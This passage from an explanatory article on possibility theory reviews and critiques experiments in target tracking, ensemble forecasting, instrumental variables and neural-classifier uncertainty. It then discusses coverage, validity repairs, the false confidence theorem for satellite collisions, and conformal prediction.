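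A Bayesian who assumes uniform noise within 0.5 °C and starts from a uniform prior also reaches [9.8, 10.3] after four readings, but spreads probability evenly over that interval and would bet at even odds that the temperature is below 10.05 °C. Those odds depend on the errors being independent and equally frequent at every size, and the maker guaranteed neither. The possibility function gives "below 10.05 °C" possibility 1 and necessity 0. If the errors are independent, this answer is too cautious. Fifty readings that scatter symmetrically around one value are strong evidence about the temperature, and a technician who keeps only the interval discards most of that evidence.

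## Experiments with misstated or partly known models

In the well example, a Gaussian noise function gave the same estimate as Gaussian Bayes, as it does for any linear model with Gaussian errors. The two calculations can differ when the model is nonlinear, and experiments are needed to measure by how much. Houssineau is an author of every study below. The tracking and forecasting studies all use simulated data, so the experimenters know the true answer but also choose what goes wrong.

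### Particles for a function that nobody can sample

Suppose a submarine's acoustic sensor takes a bearing on another vessel every 40 seconds, and a tracker uses these bearings to estimate the vessel's position and velocity. A bearing gives direction but not distance, so the tracker cannot determine the distance until the submarine changes course. A bearing is also a nonlinear function of position, so Kalman's formulas do not apply.

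The usual tool for such problems is the particle filter, which holds thousands of candidate states of the vessel, called particles. At each step it moves every particle according to a model of the vessel's motion, adds a random disturbance, and weights the particle by the likelihood of the new bearing. It then resamples, drawing a new set in which particles with high weights appear several times and those with low weights mostly disappear. The probability that the vessel is in some area is the share of the total weight held by particles in that area.

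A possibility function does not give frequencies, so nobody can draw random samples from it directly. In *Robust TMA using the possibility particle filter*, Ristic, Houssineau and Arulampalam (2018) instead use particles as a movable grid. TMA is target motion analysis, the engineers' name for the submarine's problem. Each particle carries the value of the possibility function at its position, and the filter approximates a supremum by the largest value among the particles. Adding more particles to an area does not increase its support, because copies do not raise a maximum.

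The particles must still be drawn from some probability density. Ristic and colleagues look for the most spread-out density that nowhere exceeds the possibility function, and approximate it by a method they call water pouring. The method is like pouring water with a total area of 1 under the curve, so that the surface is flat wherever the curve leaves room. For G(0, 1), the density is flat at 0.23 out to 1.72 spreads on each side of the centre, and follows the curve beyond that. About 11% of the particles land more than 2 spreads from the centre, compared with 4.6% under a Gaussian probability distribution.

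The recipe is flawed because a density depends on the unit of length and a possibility does not. If the spread is 1 km, the flat part reaches 1.7 km from the centre when the engineer works in kilometres and 4.3 km in metres. The exact answer stays the same, since the particles are only used to find a maximum, but the quality of the approximation can change. Kimchaiwong and colleagues describe a version that avoids this by comparing the probability and possibility of whole events. They add that it is hard to compute except for lists of values or in one dimension, and in their work they sample from the density proportional to f and use f(x) as the weight.

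In the prediction step, the possibility of a new position is a supremum over all the earlier states that could have led there, so an accurate calculation compares each of N new particles with all N old ones. Ristic and colleagues compare each new particle only with the one it came from, which takes much less computation but can understate the supremum. *Sequential Monte Carlo algorithms for a class of outer measures* tests several variants with between 128 and 1,024 particles. The best variant at every size made all N² comparisons. It was competitive with a particle filter that had the correct Gaussian noise distribution and also made N² comparisons.

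### Losing a target

In the submarine simulation, the tracker starts with a distance estimate of 10 km and a spread of 3.5 km. Ristic and colleagues first drew the bearing errors from a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 1°. The standard particle filter used the same distribution as its noise model, and the possibility filter used the noise function G(0, 1°). With 20,000 particles each, both filters had the same average error over 500 runs, close to the theoretical lower limit, and neither ever lost the target.

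In the second set of runs, they drew the errors from Student's t distribution with a scale of 1°, while both filters still assumed Gaussian noise of 1°. The number of degrees of freedom controls the tails of this distribution, which is Gaussian when the number is infinite. They also cut the number of particles to 2,000 or 5,000, and counted a run as divergent if the final position error was more than 1 km. The table gives the percentage of divergent runs out of 500.

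| Degrees of freedom | Probability of an error above 3° | Standard, 2,000 particles | Possibility, 2,000 | Standard, 5,000 | Possibility, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.8% | 45.2 | 25.0 | 33.4 | 19.0 |
| 5 | 3.0% | 23.4 | 5.4 | 13.2 | 4.2 |
| 8 | 1.7% | 16.4 | 2.0 | 7.0 | 0.8 |
| Infinite (Gaussian) | 0.3% | 7.2 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The possibility filter does better in every row, and most of the gaps are too large to be chance. With 8 degrees of freedom and 2,000 particles, for example, the standard filter lost the target in 82 runs and the possibility filter in 10. But in the bottom row, where both filters modelled the noise correctly, the standard filter still lost the target in 36 of 500 runs. It did so because it had too few particles, which must also explain part of the gap in the other rows. No run combined heavy-tailed noise with 20,000 particles, so the results don't show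 how much of the gap would remain with plenty of particles.

The resampling step probably explains much of the difference. Suppose one bearing is 3° off. Particles at the vessel's true position get exp(−4.5), or 0.011, times the weight of particles that match the bad bearing, so the standard filter copies them about 1/90 as often. With few particles, that can remove all the particles near the true position. The possibility filter applies water pouring to the weights. When most of its 2,000 particles have appreciable weight, the water level is about 1/2,000, so a particle with weight 0.011 is as likely to survive as the best one. It keeps its low weight, which later bearings can raise again.

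The experiment compares two ways of using a wrong Gaussian assumption. Someone using a probabilistic filter who suspected heavy tails would have changed that assumption. If a bearing is 5° off, the Gaussian curve multiplies the weight of the true position by 4 × 10⁻⁶ in both filters, while the t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom multiplies it by 0.011. A particle filter with the t distribution would have been the natural comparison, since it is as easy to use as one with the Gaussian. The possibility filter lost 19% of targets in the top row, with 5,000 particles, which suggests that it would also have benefited from a noise function with heavier tails.

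### Detection probabilities within limits

Tracking also involves determining whether a target is present. The standard Bernoulli filter handles a single target that may appear or disappear, and it needs each sensor's detection probability, the probability that the sensor detects a target that is there. In practice this probability depends on signal strength, which is unknown. In *Target tracking in the framework of possibility theory*, Ristic and colleagues replace the single probability with an interval.

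The filter uses two possibilities for each sensor, one for detecting a target and one for missing it. If the detection probability lies between 0.6 and 1, detection has possibility 1 and a miss has possibility 0.4. When a sensor detects nothing, the possibility that a target is present is multiplied by 0.4 relative to the possibility that there is none. If nothing is known about the sensor, a miss has possibility 1, so detecting nothing does not change the relative possibility of a target.

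The simulated target moves for 140 seconds among five receivers, which measure Doppler shifts, the changes in frequency that the target's motion causes. Each receiver also produces an average of 0.5 false alarms per step. Ristic and colleagues start from complete ignorance about whether a target is present. They declare one when the possibility of presence exceeds that of absence by at least 0.5, which means the necessity of presence is at least 0.5. They ran the filter 100 times for each of three intervals, using 10,000 particles.

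| Assumed detection probability | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.4 to 1 | No track in about 10% of runs |
| 0.6 to 1 | Smallest error overall |
| 0.8 to 1 | Found the target soonest, but sometimes lost it |

A wider interval makes each detection weaker evidence of position. Suppose a receiver reports one shift. Dividing the Poisson distribution of false alarms by its peak gives "one false alarm" a possibility of 0.5. A target state that contradicts the report requires both a miss and a false alarm, so with the interval from 0.4 to 1 its possibility is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 times that of a state that fits. With the interval from 0.8 to 1, it is only 0.1 times. The narrower interval therefore locates the target faster, but it gives each miss too much weight.

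Ristic and colleagues explain the success of the middle interval by its fit to the true detection probabilities, which varied with distance. But under the formula that generated the data, the farthest receiver, 13 km from the target at the start, had a detection probability below 0.4, outside all three intervals. It is mildly encouraging that the filter still worked. In practice, though, the tracker would have to choose the interval without seeing the errors, and the choice clearly affected the results. The experiment also did not include the standard Bernoulli filter, which could have used one rough average probability for all five receivers, so it shows that the method works, but not whether it is better than the standard filter.

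*A linear algorithm for multi-target tracking in the context of possibility theory* (Houssineau, 2018) extends the approach to an unknown number of targets, again with simulated data. The tracker can start with no information about how many targets there are by giving every number possibility 1. The standard method estimates the number by integrating a density of targets over the area, and Houssineau concedes that the possibilistic version cannot do this.

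### Small ensembles

Forecasters of large systems such as the weather often use the ensemble Kalman filter. It runs the forecasting model from several starting states and uses the mean and covariance of the results in Kalman's update. (A covariance matrix holds the variance of each component and the relations between components.) When the ensemble is small compared with the number of components, the filter underestimates the uncertainty in its estimates and produces false relations between components. Forecasters compensate by inflating the covariance and cutting the relations between distant components, and they tune both adjustments by hand.

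Kimchaiwong and colleagues build a possibilistic version. One ensemble member starts at the best-supported state and has weight 1. Each of the others is weighted by the possibility of its starting state and keeps that weight as the model moves it. A transformation maps the best-supported value to the new best-supported value, so the first member is always the centre, and the filter never has to estimate a mean by averaging.

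The filter then fits a Gaussian possibility function around that centre m. The function must be at least as high as the weight w_i at the position x_i of every member, so that the fit adds no information at those points, and among the functions that satisfy this the filter takes the one with the smallest volume under it. In one dimension the solution is

s² = max (x_i − m)² / (−2 log w_i),

with the maximum over all members except the central one. Suppose G(0, 1) describes the starting state and two members start at distances of 1 and 2, with weights of 0.61 and 0.135. If the model carries them to distances of 0.9 and 2.5 from the centre, the first requires a spread of at least 0.9 and the second a spread of at least 1.25, so the fit has a spread of 1.25. If the model had merely doubled every distance, either member alone would have given the exact spread of 2.

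With several components, the fit becomes a constrained optimisation over matrices. An engineer can require two components to be independent given the others by fixing an entry of the inverse covariance matrix at 0. The optimiser then makes the function less informative by as much as needed to satisfy the constraint. This makes both of the forecasters' adjustments at once, without tuning, and is perhaps the paper's most useful idea.

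The tests start with a linear model, for which the ordinary Kalman filter gives the best possible answer. Kimchaiwong and colleagues generated the data from the probability model that the rival filters assume, because a possibility function cannot generate random scenarios. They explain that the ideal would be many real data sets with known true states. With an ensemble of 2n + 1 members for n components, and every component observed, the possibilistic filter's variance was at least four orders of magnitude closer to the Kalman filter's than the variance of the square-root filter, a standard ensemble method. Its estimates were closer by a similar factor. One sentence in the paper reverses the two filters, but the discussion that follows it and the conclusion agree with this reading. The gap was smaller when measured against the true state, because even the best filter has some error.

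A third competitor, the unscented filter, came even closer to the Kalman filter. It is a probabilistic method that places its points by a fixed rule instead of at random. The possibilistic filter also uses a fixed rule to add the model's uncertainty, whereas the square-root filter draws random disturbances. Much of the possibilistic filter's advantage over the square-root filter may therefore come from avoiding random draws, which a probabilistic filter can also do.

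The possibilistic filter's results are stronger when only one component is observable. With five components and 11 ensemble members, the square-root filter and the filter that randomly perturbs the observations both had larger errors than the Kalman filter but smaller estimated variances. The filter with perturbed observations grew steadily more overconfident. In 1,000 runs, the possibilistic filter's errors stayed in proportion to its stated spread over all 100 steps, and fixing most entries of the inverse matrix at 0 hardly changed this. The results were similar with a nonlinear model derived from Lorenz 96, a standard simplified model of the atmosphere, although there all three main filters did about equally well when every component was observable. The two ensemble filters appear to have run without the hand-tuned adjustments that forecasters normally add, so the comparison probably favors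 the new method.

| | Possibilistic filter | Standard ensemble filters |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest ensemble for n components | n + 1 members | can be far below n |
| Computing the covariance | slow optimisation | about 0.1 ms for 32 components |
| Accuracy of the covariance from Gaussian samples | improves sharply at about n² members | improves gradually |

A single run with 64 components took more than 30 minutes, so Kimchaiwong and colleagues did only 50 runs at that size. The present method needs more ensemble members than components, so it cannot work for weather models, which have millions of components and ensembles of perhaps a hundred members. The tests also did not include the case that motivates the method, in which the forecasting model differs from the real system in an unknown way.

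### An instrument that may be invalid

Economists work with partly known models when they estimate the effect of a treatment that people choose. Students who take more tutoring may also be more motivated, so comparing their marks with those of other students mixes the effect of tutoring with that of motivation. Economists can separate the two with an instrument, a variable that changes the treatment but has no other connection with the outcome. Suppose a lottery hands out tutoring vouchers, and the winners take 4 more hours of tutoring and score 8 more marks. If the voucher affects marks only through tutoring, each hour of tutoring adds 2 marks.

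That condition, which economists call exogeneity, is hard to verify. Winning the lottery might also encourage students and so raise their marks by up to 2, apart from any effect of the tutoring. The tutoring would then account for 6 to 8 marks, so an hour of it would be worth 1.5 to 2 marks, and more data from the same lottery could not narrow that range. In *Possibilistic Instrumental Variable Regression with Potentially Invalid Instruments*, Steiner, Houssineau and Steel (2026) present a method in which the user specifies a set of possible violations of exogeneity and infers the treatment effect conditional on that set. They say it can give valid results even with a single instrument that may be invalid.

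A possibility function suits this problem well. If every direct effect from 0 to 2 marks has possibility 1, the supremum gives every value from 1.5 to 2 marks per hour possibility 1, and sampling error adds sloping sides. A uniform probability distribution for the direct effect would add unsupported odds within that range, as a uniform prior did for the temperature of the well. The economists Timothy Conley, Christian Hansen and Peter Rossi proposed a non-Bayesian method in 2012, which computes a confidence interval for each allowed violation and reports the union. In a large sample that union is the same range, so any advantage of the possibilistic method has to come in small samples, or where some violations are better supported than others.

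### Uncertainty in neural classifiers

An image classifier gives each class a probability, and it may give one class a high probability even when the picture is unlike anything in its training data. A second-order classifier also estimates how strongly the training data support those probabilities. Evidential methods are a common type of second-order classifier. They are fast, but critics object that their training objectives are not clearly connected to uncertainty. Averaging several separately trained networks, also called an ensemble, works well but multiplies the computation.

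*Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning*, by Ni, Houssineau and colleagues, derives an objective from possibility theory. Their method, DAPPr, first gives each setting of the network's weights the possibility exp(−loss), rescaled to peak at 1. For a given image, the possibility of a vector of class probabilities is then the highest possibility of any weights that produce it. This is the change-of-variable rule, which takes a supremum over the weights where a Bayesian method would need an integral over millions of them.

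The supremum is still too hard to compute, so Ni and colleagues assume that a large network can change its answer for one training image without harming its answers for the others. With the usual loss, the possibility of a prediction for a training image then equals the probability that the prediction gives to the correct label. DAPPr trains the network to output a possibility function of a standard shape, the Dirichlet, by lowering that function where it most exceeds this target. A further penalty discourages support for wrong classes.

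The training objective seems at odds with the theory. It is satisfied when the network's function lies below the target everywhere, so it allows a function that is more informative than the evidence warrants. Kimchaiwong and colleagues instead required that their Gaussian fit never fall below its target. Ni and colleagues recognise that their function could become arbitrarily sharp, and they use the penalty to prevent this. The derivation covers only training images, so experiments are needed to show whether the network becomes uncertain about unfamiliar ones.

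The table compares DAPPr with the best other single network in each test and with an ensemble of ordinary networks. Accuracy is the percentage of correct answers. Detection is a score out of 100 for how well the stated uncertainty separates familiar from unfamiliar pictures. All figures are averages over five runs.

| Test | DAPPr | Best other single network | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes), accuracy | 92.0 | 91.9 | 93.8 |
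| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), accuracy | 70.9 | 69.9 | 75.5 |
| CIFAR-100, detecting Tiny ImageNet pictures | 79.1 | 80.6 | 80.0 |
| Bird species, accuracy | 56.0 | 51.8 | 52.6 |
| Bird species, detecting pictures of places | 59.4 | 55.7 | 47.2 |

DAPPr outperforms other single networks slightly on the CIFAR datasets and clearly on the bird dataset, where it also beats the ensemble. The CIFAR figures for the evidential methods come from an earlier paper by another group, but Ni and colleagues ran the bird comparisons themselves. They also fine-tuned the language model Mistral-7B on science questions. On that task, DAPPr was slightly more accurate than the best evidential method (89.5% against 88.7%) and better at detecting questions from other datasets, but its confidence matched its accuracy a little less well.

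These baselines are much stronger than the ones in the tracking studies, since they include methods designed for the same purpose. However, they test the whole method, and one comparison within the paper suggests that the possibilistic part is not enough by itself. Without the penalty on wrong classes, DAPPr's average detection score on the birds falls from 72.2 to 53.7, below an ordinary classifier's 62.4. On a set of dog breeds, it falls from 85.5 to 73.0, while an ordinary classifier scores 80.9. The penalty does not work by itself either, because adding it to the basic evidential method cut that method's accuracy on the birds to below 1%.

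Ni and colleagues also trained DAPPr and the basic evidential method on growing portions of CIFAR-100. Uncertainty that comes from ignorance should fall as data accumulate. DAPPr's uncertainty fell throughout, while the evidential method's rose at some points. This is the paper's most direct check of the theory, because a method could score well at detection even if its uncertainty measure did not shrink with more data.

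## How often the resulting regions contain the truth

The tracking experiments mostly measured how far the best estimate was from the truth. Anyone acting on a posterior also needs to know how much to trust the range around that estimate.

### Reporting a posterior

After four readings in the well, with the noise function G(0, 0.25), the technician's posterior was G(10.05, 0.125). A report of it gives the best value, 10.05 °C, and one or more level sets, which contain every value whose possibility is at least a chosen α. The level set runs from 9.90 to 10.20 °C at α = 0.5 and from 9.74 to 10.36 °C at α = 0.05. For a continuous function, the claim that the truth lies in the level set at α has necessity 1 − α, because the possibilities outside the set stay below α but come arbitrarily close to it. Level sets remain level sets after a one-to-one change of scale, but the shortest interval holding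 95% of a probability distribution may no longer be the shortest once converted.

Each claim has a possibility and a necessity. The claim that the value is below 10.3 °C has possibility 1, and its opposite has possibility 0.14, so the claim has necessity 0.86. The report should also state the consistency, 0.35.

Nothing so far guarantees that a necessity of 0.95 corresponds to 95% confidence. The level set at 0.05 contains the values that are at least a twentieth as well supported as the best one. How often such sets contain the truth over repeated measurements, called their coverage, is a separate question.

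### Coverage in the Gaussian case

Suppose the errors are independent and Gaussian with a known standard deviation, and somebody measures d fixed quantities once each, starting from the constant function. Let r² be the sum of the squared errors, in units of the standard deviation. The posterior possibility of the true values is exp(−r²/2), which is at least 0.05 when r² is at most −2 log 0.05 = 5.99. Since r² follows the chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, the coverage is the probability that a variable with this distribution is at most 5.99.

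| Number of quantities | Coverage of the level set at 0.05 | Its radius, in standard deviations | Radius needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.6% | 2.45 | 1.96 |
| 2 | 95.0% | 2.45 | 2.45 |
| 3 | 88.8% | 2.45 | 2.80 |
| 10 | 18.4% | 2.45 | 4.28 |

With two quantities the match is exact, because the probability that r² exceeds t is exp(−t/2), the same formula as the possibility. Each additional quantity adds 1 to the average of r², while the threshold stays at 5.99. The Bayesian 95% region with a flat prior does better because it grows with d, and it contains the truth exactly 95% of the time in every row.

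Taking a supremum to remove an unknown also affects coverage. When the standard deviation is removed this way, the level set at 0.05 for the mean contains the true mean 86% of the time after two readings and 96% after five, and coverage approaches 98.6% as the number of readings grows. With an informative prior, coverage depends on the true value. For example, with the prior G(0, 1) and one reading of standard deviation 1, the level set at 0.05 almost always contains a true value of 0, but contains a true value of 4 only 30% of the time.

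### Validity and Martin's repair

A method is valid if, whatever the true value θ, the data give θ a possibility of α or less with probability at most α, for every α from 0 to 1. The level set at 0.05 then misses the truth at most 5% of the time. The statistician Ryan Martin has a general way to obtain this property, which *Possibilistic inferential models* sets out. It uses the relative likelihood R(z, θ) of a value θ given the data z only to rank how well data sets and candidates fit each other. It then replaces the possibility of each candidate by

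g(θ) = P_θ(R(Z, θ) ≤ R(z, θ)),

which is the probability, if θ were true, of data Z that fit θ no better than the observed data do.

In the example of the thermometer in melting ice, starting from a flat possibility function, the reading of 2 °C gave "no offset" a possibility of 0.25. If there is no offset, readings of −1, 0 and 1 °C fit that candidate as well as they fit any other, and only a reading of 2 °C fits it worse. A reading of 2 °C occurs one time in ten when there is no offset, so the repaired possibility is 0.1. Offsets of 1 °C and 2 °C keep possibility 1.

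Validity can be proved by listing all possible data sets from the worst fit with the true value θ to the best. The repaired possibility of θ is the total probability of the data sets up to and including the observed one and any ties. This total is at most α only if the observed data fall in an initial stretch of the list whose total probability is at most α, which happens with probability at most α.

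The guarantee extends to claims. A true claim contains the true value θ, so its possibility is at least g(θ). The chance that at least one true claim gets a possibility of α or less is therefore at most α, so the guarantee holds even if an opponent chooses the claim after seeing the data.

g(θ) is a p-value, and like other p-values it has the drawback of depending on when the experimenter planned to stop collecting data. For the coin that landed heads 3 times in 12 tosses, the raw possibility of a fair coin was 0.21 whatever the plan. If the experimenter planned 12 tosses, the repair gives 0.146, the probability that a fair coin lands heads at most 3 or at least 9 times. If the plan was to stop at the third head, the repair gives 0.158. The repair therefore violates the likelihood principle, one of the four criteria that favoured the constant function. Martin, Prim and colleagues (2026),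 in *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens*, accept this. They argue that nobody can reliably judge whether data conflict with a hypothesis without considering what other data might have occurred.

Houssineau recommends computing the raw posterior first and then repairing it. The order matters because multiplying repaired functions can destroy their validity. Each of two independent repaired functions gives the truth a value of 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time, but the product of the two values, before any rescaling, can be that low 20% of the time. Könecke and colleagues instead combine m independent valid functions with the formula 1 − (1 − min)^m, where min is the smallest of the m values. The result is valid because the smallest value is at most t with probability at most 1 − (1 − t)^m. When they merged eleven data sets in an engineering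 challenge, the combined function peaked at only 0.363, which they attribute to an approximate noise model and a fixed set of random seeds.

Validity alone is easy to achieve, since the constant function 1 is valid. The repair is useful because it is also efficient. In large samples with a fixed number of unknowns, the repaired function approaches the Gaussian tail curve with the smallest spread that standard theory allows. However, the repair takes more computation, because each candidate value needs its own batch of simulated data sets unless a formula exists.

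The repair also doesn't correct a bad estimate. In the workshop that measures each rod twice with one gauge, the best-supported standard deviation approaches 0.71 times the true value as the number of rods grows. With a hundred rods and typical data, the repaired level set at 0.05 runs from about 0.49 to 1.13 times the true value, so it contains the truth, but the best-supported value is still too low.

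### Satellites and false confidence

Engineers who track satellites estimate the probability that two of them will collide. In a simplified case, they collide if they pass within 10 m of each other, and the measured separation has independent Gaussian errors with standard deviation σ in each of two directions. With a flat prior on the separation, the posterior density is at most 1/(2πσ²). The collision zone has an area of 100π m², so its probability is at most 50/σ², with σ in metres. The probability of a miss is therefore at least 99.5% if σ is 100 m and at least 99.995% if σ is 1 km, whatever the measured separation, even if the satellites are on a collision course. Worse data make the satellites look safer, an effect that engineers call probability dilution.

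Michael Balch, Ryan Martin and Scott Ferson traced the effect to a general result in *Satellite conjunction analysis and the false confidence theorem* (2017). If a method turns every data set into a probability density with a finite peak for the unknown quantity, then for any true value, any required confidence and any frequency below 1, there is a false claim to which the method gives at least that confidence at least that often.

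We can see why with a confidence of 0.95 and a frequency of 99%. We can choose a height M that the density stays below in at least 99% of data sets. In those data sets, an interval of width 0.05/M around the true value has a probability of at most 0.05. The claim that the truth lies outside this interval is false, yet it has a probability of at least 0.95.

Under a valid possibility function, an interval containing the true value is at least as possible as that value, however narrow the interval is. The false claim that the true value lies outside the interval therefore has a necessity of at most 1 minus the possibility of the true value, which exceeds 0.95 in at most 5% of data sets. Taking a maximum does not guarantee this limit by itself. With ten Gaussian quantities, the raw posterior used as a possibility function gives the false claim "these are not the true values" a necessity above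 0.95 in 82% of data sets.

For the satellites, the raw posterior is already valid because the separation has two components. When σ is 100 m, the necessity of a miss reaches 0.95 only if the measured separation is at least 255 m, and satellites on a collision course produce such a measurement at most 5% of the time.

### How much the theorem matters

Martin (2024), in *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?*, concedes that such claims in a sense obviously exist, and that this is partly why statisticians have largely not taken the theorem seriously. For a continuous quantity, a claim that excludes only a tiny interval is nearly certain to be true before anybody looks at the data. He therefore looks for claims of ordinary size. For a Gaussian measurement and a flat prior, he proves that the theorem's problem affects the claim "the truth lies outside this curved convex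 region" when the truth is on the region's edge. The claim contains everything on the far side of a straight line that touches the edge at the truth. Over repeated data, the posterior probability of that far side is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the rest of the claim always adds to it. Claims with straight boundaries do not have this problem.

*An exposition of the false confidence theorem* (Carmichael and Williams, 2018) also finds that the severity of false confidence varies. When the unknown is the upper limit of one uniform distribution, the posterior usually concentrates near the truth. When the unknown is the product of two such limits, with a true value of 10 and a single observation from each distribution, the posterior probability of the interval from 4 to 16 is practically never above 0.5.

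Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, attribute the problem to the flat prior rather than to the use of probability. As with the cube's length and volume, a prior that is flat over positions is not flat over distances. They instead use a confidence distribution, a probability distribution placed directly on the distance and constructed so that its intervals contain the true distance at their stated rates. In their example, a collision means a distance below 2, the true distance is 1.99, the measured distance is 5 and σ is 2.5.

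| Method | Support for a collision | Support for a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes, flat prior on positions | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Confidence distribution for the distance | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| Possibility function for the position | 0.49 (possibility) | 0.51 (necessity) |
| Repair applied to the distance alone | 0.22 (possibility) | 0.78 (necessity) |

So probability can give a calibrated answer to the question that matters here. The theorem still applies to the confidence distribution, but only to claims such as "not within a millimetre of the true distance", which no operator asks about. However, each quantity of interest needs its own confidence distribution, because it cannot be derived from a joint one. The possibility function for the position has one guarantee that covers every question about the satellites, and its 0.49 reflects the extra caution this requires.

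A Bayesian can also defend the original collision probability. If true separations were spread evenly over the region, only about one in 200 pairs with a measured separation of zero and a σ of 100 m would collide. The probability is right as an average over all encounters, whereas validity is a guarantee about the dangerous ones. Operators need the average to predict the number of collisions and validity to avoid overlooking one. However, Morris, Hejduk and Newman warn in *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation* that the collision probability rests on a hidden assumption, so totals built from it may not match the long-term frequency of collisions.

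Practitioners already know about the problem. Hejduk, Snow and Newman, who work on NASA's collision assessments, say in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for "Dilution Region" Events* that the collision probability can create a false sense of safety when positions are very uncertain. According to Cunen and colleagues, experienced assessors treat a high probability as an alarm but not a low one as a guarantee. That helps only when the data are good enough to produce a high probability. With σ at 1 km, no measurement can produce a collision probability above 1 in 20,000. Hejduk and Snow (2024), in *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric*, complain that many proposed replacements cover the theory but not the practical questions of adoption.

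### Ten successes in ten trials

Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how probable it is that the sun will rise tomorrow, given that it has risen every day so far. Using a uniform prior for the probability of success, he found that after n successes in n trials, the probability of another success is (n + 1)/(n + 2), a result now called the rule of succession. After ten successes in ten trials, this gives 0.917. Jeffreys's prior gives 0.955, and the maximum-likelihood estimate is 1.

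Martin and colleagues apply the repair to this problem. If the success probability is 0.9, ten successes in ten trials have a relative likelihood of 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35. The outcomes that fit 0.9 no better than this are ten successes, with probability 0.35, and seven or fewer, with probability 0.07. The repaired possibility of 0.9 is the sum of these probabilities, 0.42. The repaired level set at 0.05 runs from 0.733 to 1. The raw posterior's level set starts at 0.741 and covers the truth slightly too rarely. If the true probability is 0.74, the raw set misses it 5.4% of the time, which is above the 5% limit.

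| Claim about the success probability | Probability, uniform prior | Necessity | Possibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| between 0.7 and 0.9 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.42 |
| between 0.7 and 0.96 | 0.62 | 0 | 0.72 |
| above 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 1 |
| below 0.99 | 0.90 | 0 | 1 |

If an event can never fail to occur, ten trials always yield ten successes, and a uniform prior then gives a probability of 0.90 to the false claim that the success probability is below 0.99. The claim's necessity is 0 because it excludes a success probability of 1, which explains the data perfectly. Martin and colleagues prove that widening a claim raises its necessity only if the added values include the best explanation the claim had excluded. Widening "0.7 to 0.9" to "0.7 to 0.96" therefore more than doubles the Bayesian probability but leaves the necessity at 0.

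A Bayesian can reasonably reply that anyone who takes "it never fails" seriously should not use a uniform prior, which gives that case probability 0. If the prior puts half its weight on a success probability of exactly 1 and spreads the rest evenly, ten successes raise the probability of "it never fails" to 0.92. But this result depends heavily on the weight chosen for that case, and the repaired function doesn't need such a weight.

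### When nobody knows the noise distribution

Every repair so far used the probability of other data sets under each candidate, which requires a noise distribution, and the technician at the well doesn't have one. Suppose the technician assumes Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 0.25 °C and repairs the posterior on that basis. If the errors are Gaussian but their standard deviation is actually 0.8 °C, the region from five readings that should contain the true value 95% of the time contains it 46% of the time.

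*Possibilistic inferential models* gives a version without a model, which takes the largest probability over all distributions that would make the candidate true. This version is always valid, but it is useless for a mean if every distribution is allowed. For any candidate temperature, some distribution almost always produces readings like the observed ones but very rarely produces an error large enough to bring the mean to the candidate. Every candidate then has a possibility close to 1, so the technician has to assume something about the distribution. The table gives the level set at 0.05 for the readings 10.1, 9.8, 10.3, 10.0 and 12.0 °C.

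| Assumption about the errors | Level set (°C) |
|---|---|
| Independent, Gaussian, standard deviation 0.25 | 10.22 to 10.66 |
| Independent, Gaussian, standard deviation unknown | 9.33 to 11.55 |
| Independent, mean 0, standard deviation at most 0.25 | 9.94 to 10.94 |
| Mean 0, standard deviation at most 0.25, perhaps dependent | 9.32 to 11.56 |
| Independent, as often too high as too low | every temperature |

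The second row requires knowing the shape of the noise but not its size, because the repaired function no longer depends on the standard deviation and becomes the p-value of the ordinary t-test. The next two rows apply the Chebyshev construction to the mean of the readings, and they hold for noise of any shape if the limit on the standard deviation is correct.

The last row uses only the order of the readings. If the water's temperature is m, each reading is equally likely to fall above or below m. The possibility of m is the probability that five fair coin tosses split at least as unevenly as the readings do around m. It is 1 between 10.0 and 10.3 °C, 0.375 between 9.8 and 10.0 °C and between 10.3 and 12.0 °C, and 0.0625 outside that range. Moving the outlier from 12 to 20 °C would extend the upper 0.375 step to 20 °C and change nothing else. With five readings, the possibility of a temperature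 cannot fall to 0.05, but a sixth reading would lower the outer value to 0.031.

Another option is the bootstrap, which draws new data sets from the observed readings as if they were the noise distribution. *Possibilistic inferential models* reports that this is valid in large samples and usually works in fairly small ones. But a resample can never contain a larger error than the original readings, so the method is weakest when the noise includes rare gross errors.

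Conformal prediction also ranks the data, but it predicts the next reading instead of the temperature. It adds a candidate for the next reading to the n existing readings and scores each of the n + 1 values by its distance from the mean of the others. The candidate's possibility is the share of the n + 1 values whose scores are at least as large as its own. The method assumes that the readings are exchangeable, meaning every order is equally probable. The next reading is then equally likely to take any rank, so it has one of the k largest scores with probability at most k/(n + 1). After the first four readings, a candidate of 12.0 °C for the fifth has the largest score and a possibility of 1/5. No candidate's possibility can be as low as 0.05 until there are 19 readings.

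If a thermometer always reads 0.3 °C too high, conformal regions will contain its next reading at the stated rate but may never contain the true temperature. Covering the true temperature requires testing comparable thermometers against a known standard. Suppose a laboratory checks 19 thermometers of the same model once each, and the largest error in either direction is 0.6 °C. If the technician's thermometer is exchangeable with those 19, its error exceeds 0.6 °C with probability at most 1/20, so the interval within 0.6 °C of its reading contains the true temperature at least 95% of the time. This holds whatever the distribution of the errors, but a worn thermometer is not exchangeable with 19 new ones. The 95% is an average over thermometers, so the interval for a thermometer with a constant error of 0.8 °C never contains the true temperature.

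## Decisions, betting and the Bayesian objections

Knowing how often a region contains the true value is not enough to decide what to do. Suppose a laboratory relies on a thermometer to store a batch of vaccine at the right temperature. If the thermometer's error exceeds 1 °C, the batch spoils and the laboratory loses €10,000. An insurer will cover the loss for €4,000. The claim "the error exceeds 1 °C" has possibility 0.6 and its opposite has possibility 1, so the claim has necessity 0.

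### Whether to insure

If the laboratory reads the necessity and the possibility as bounds on a probability, the probability that the batch spoils is between 0 and 0.6. The expected loss without insurance is then between 0 and 6, and the premium of 4 is within that range.

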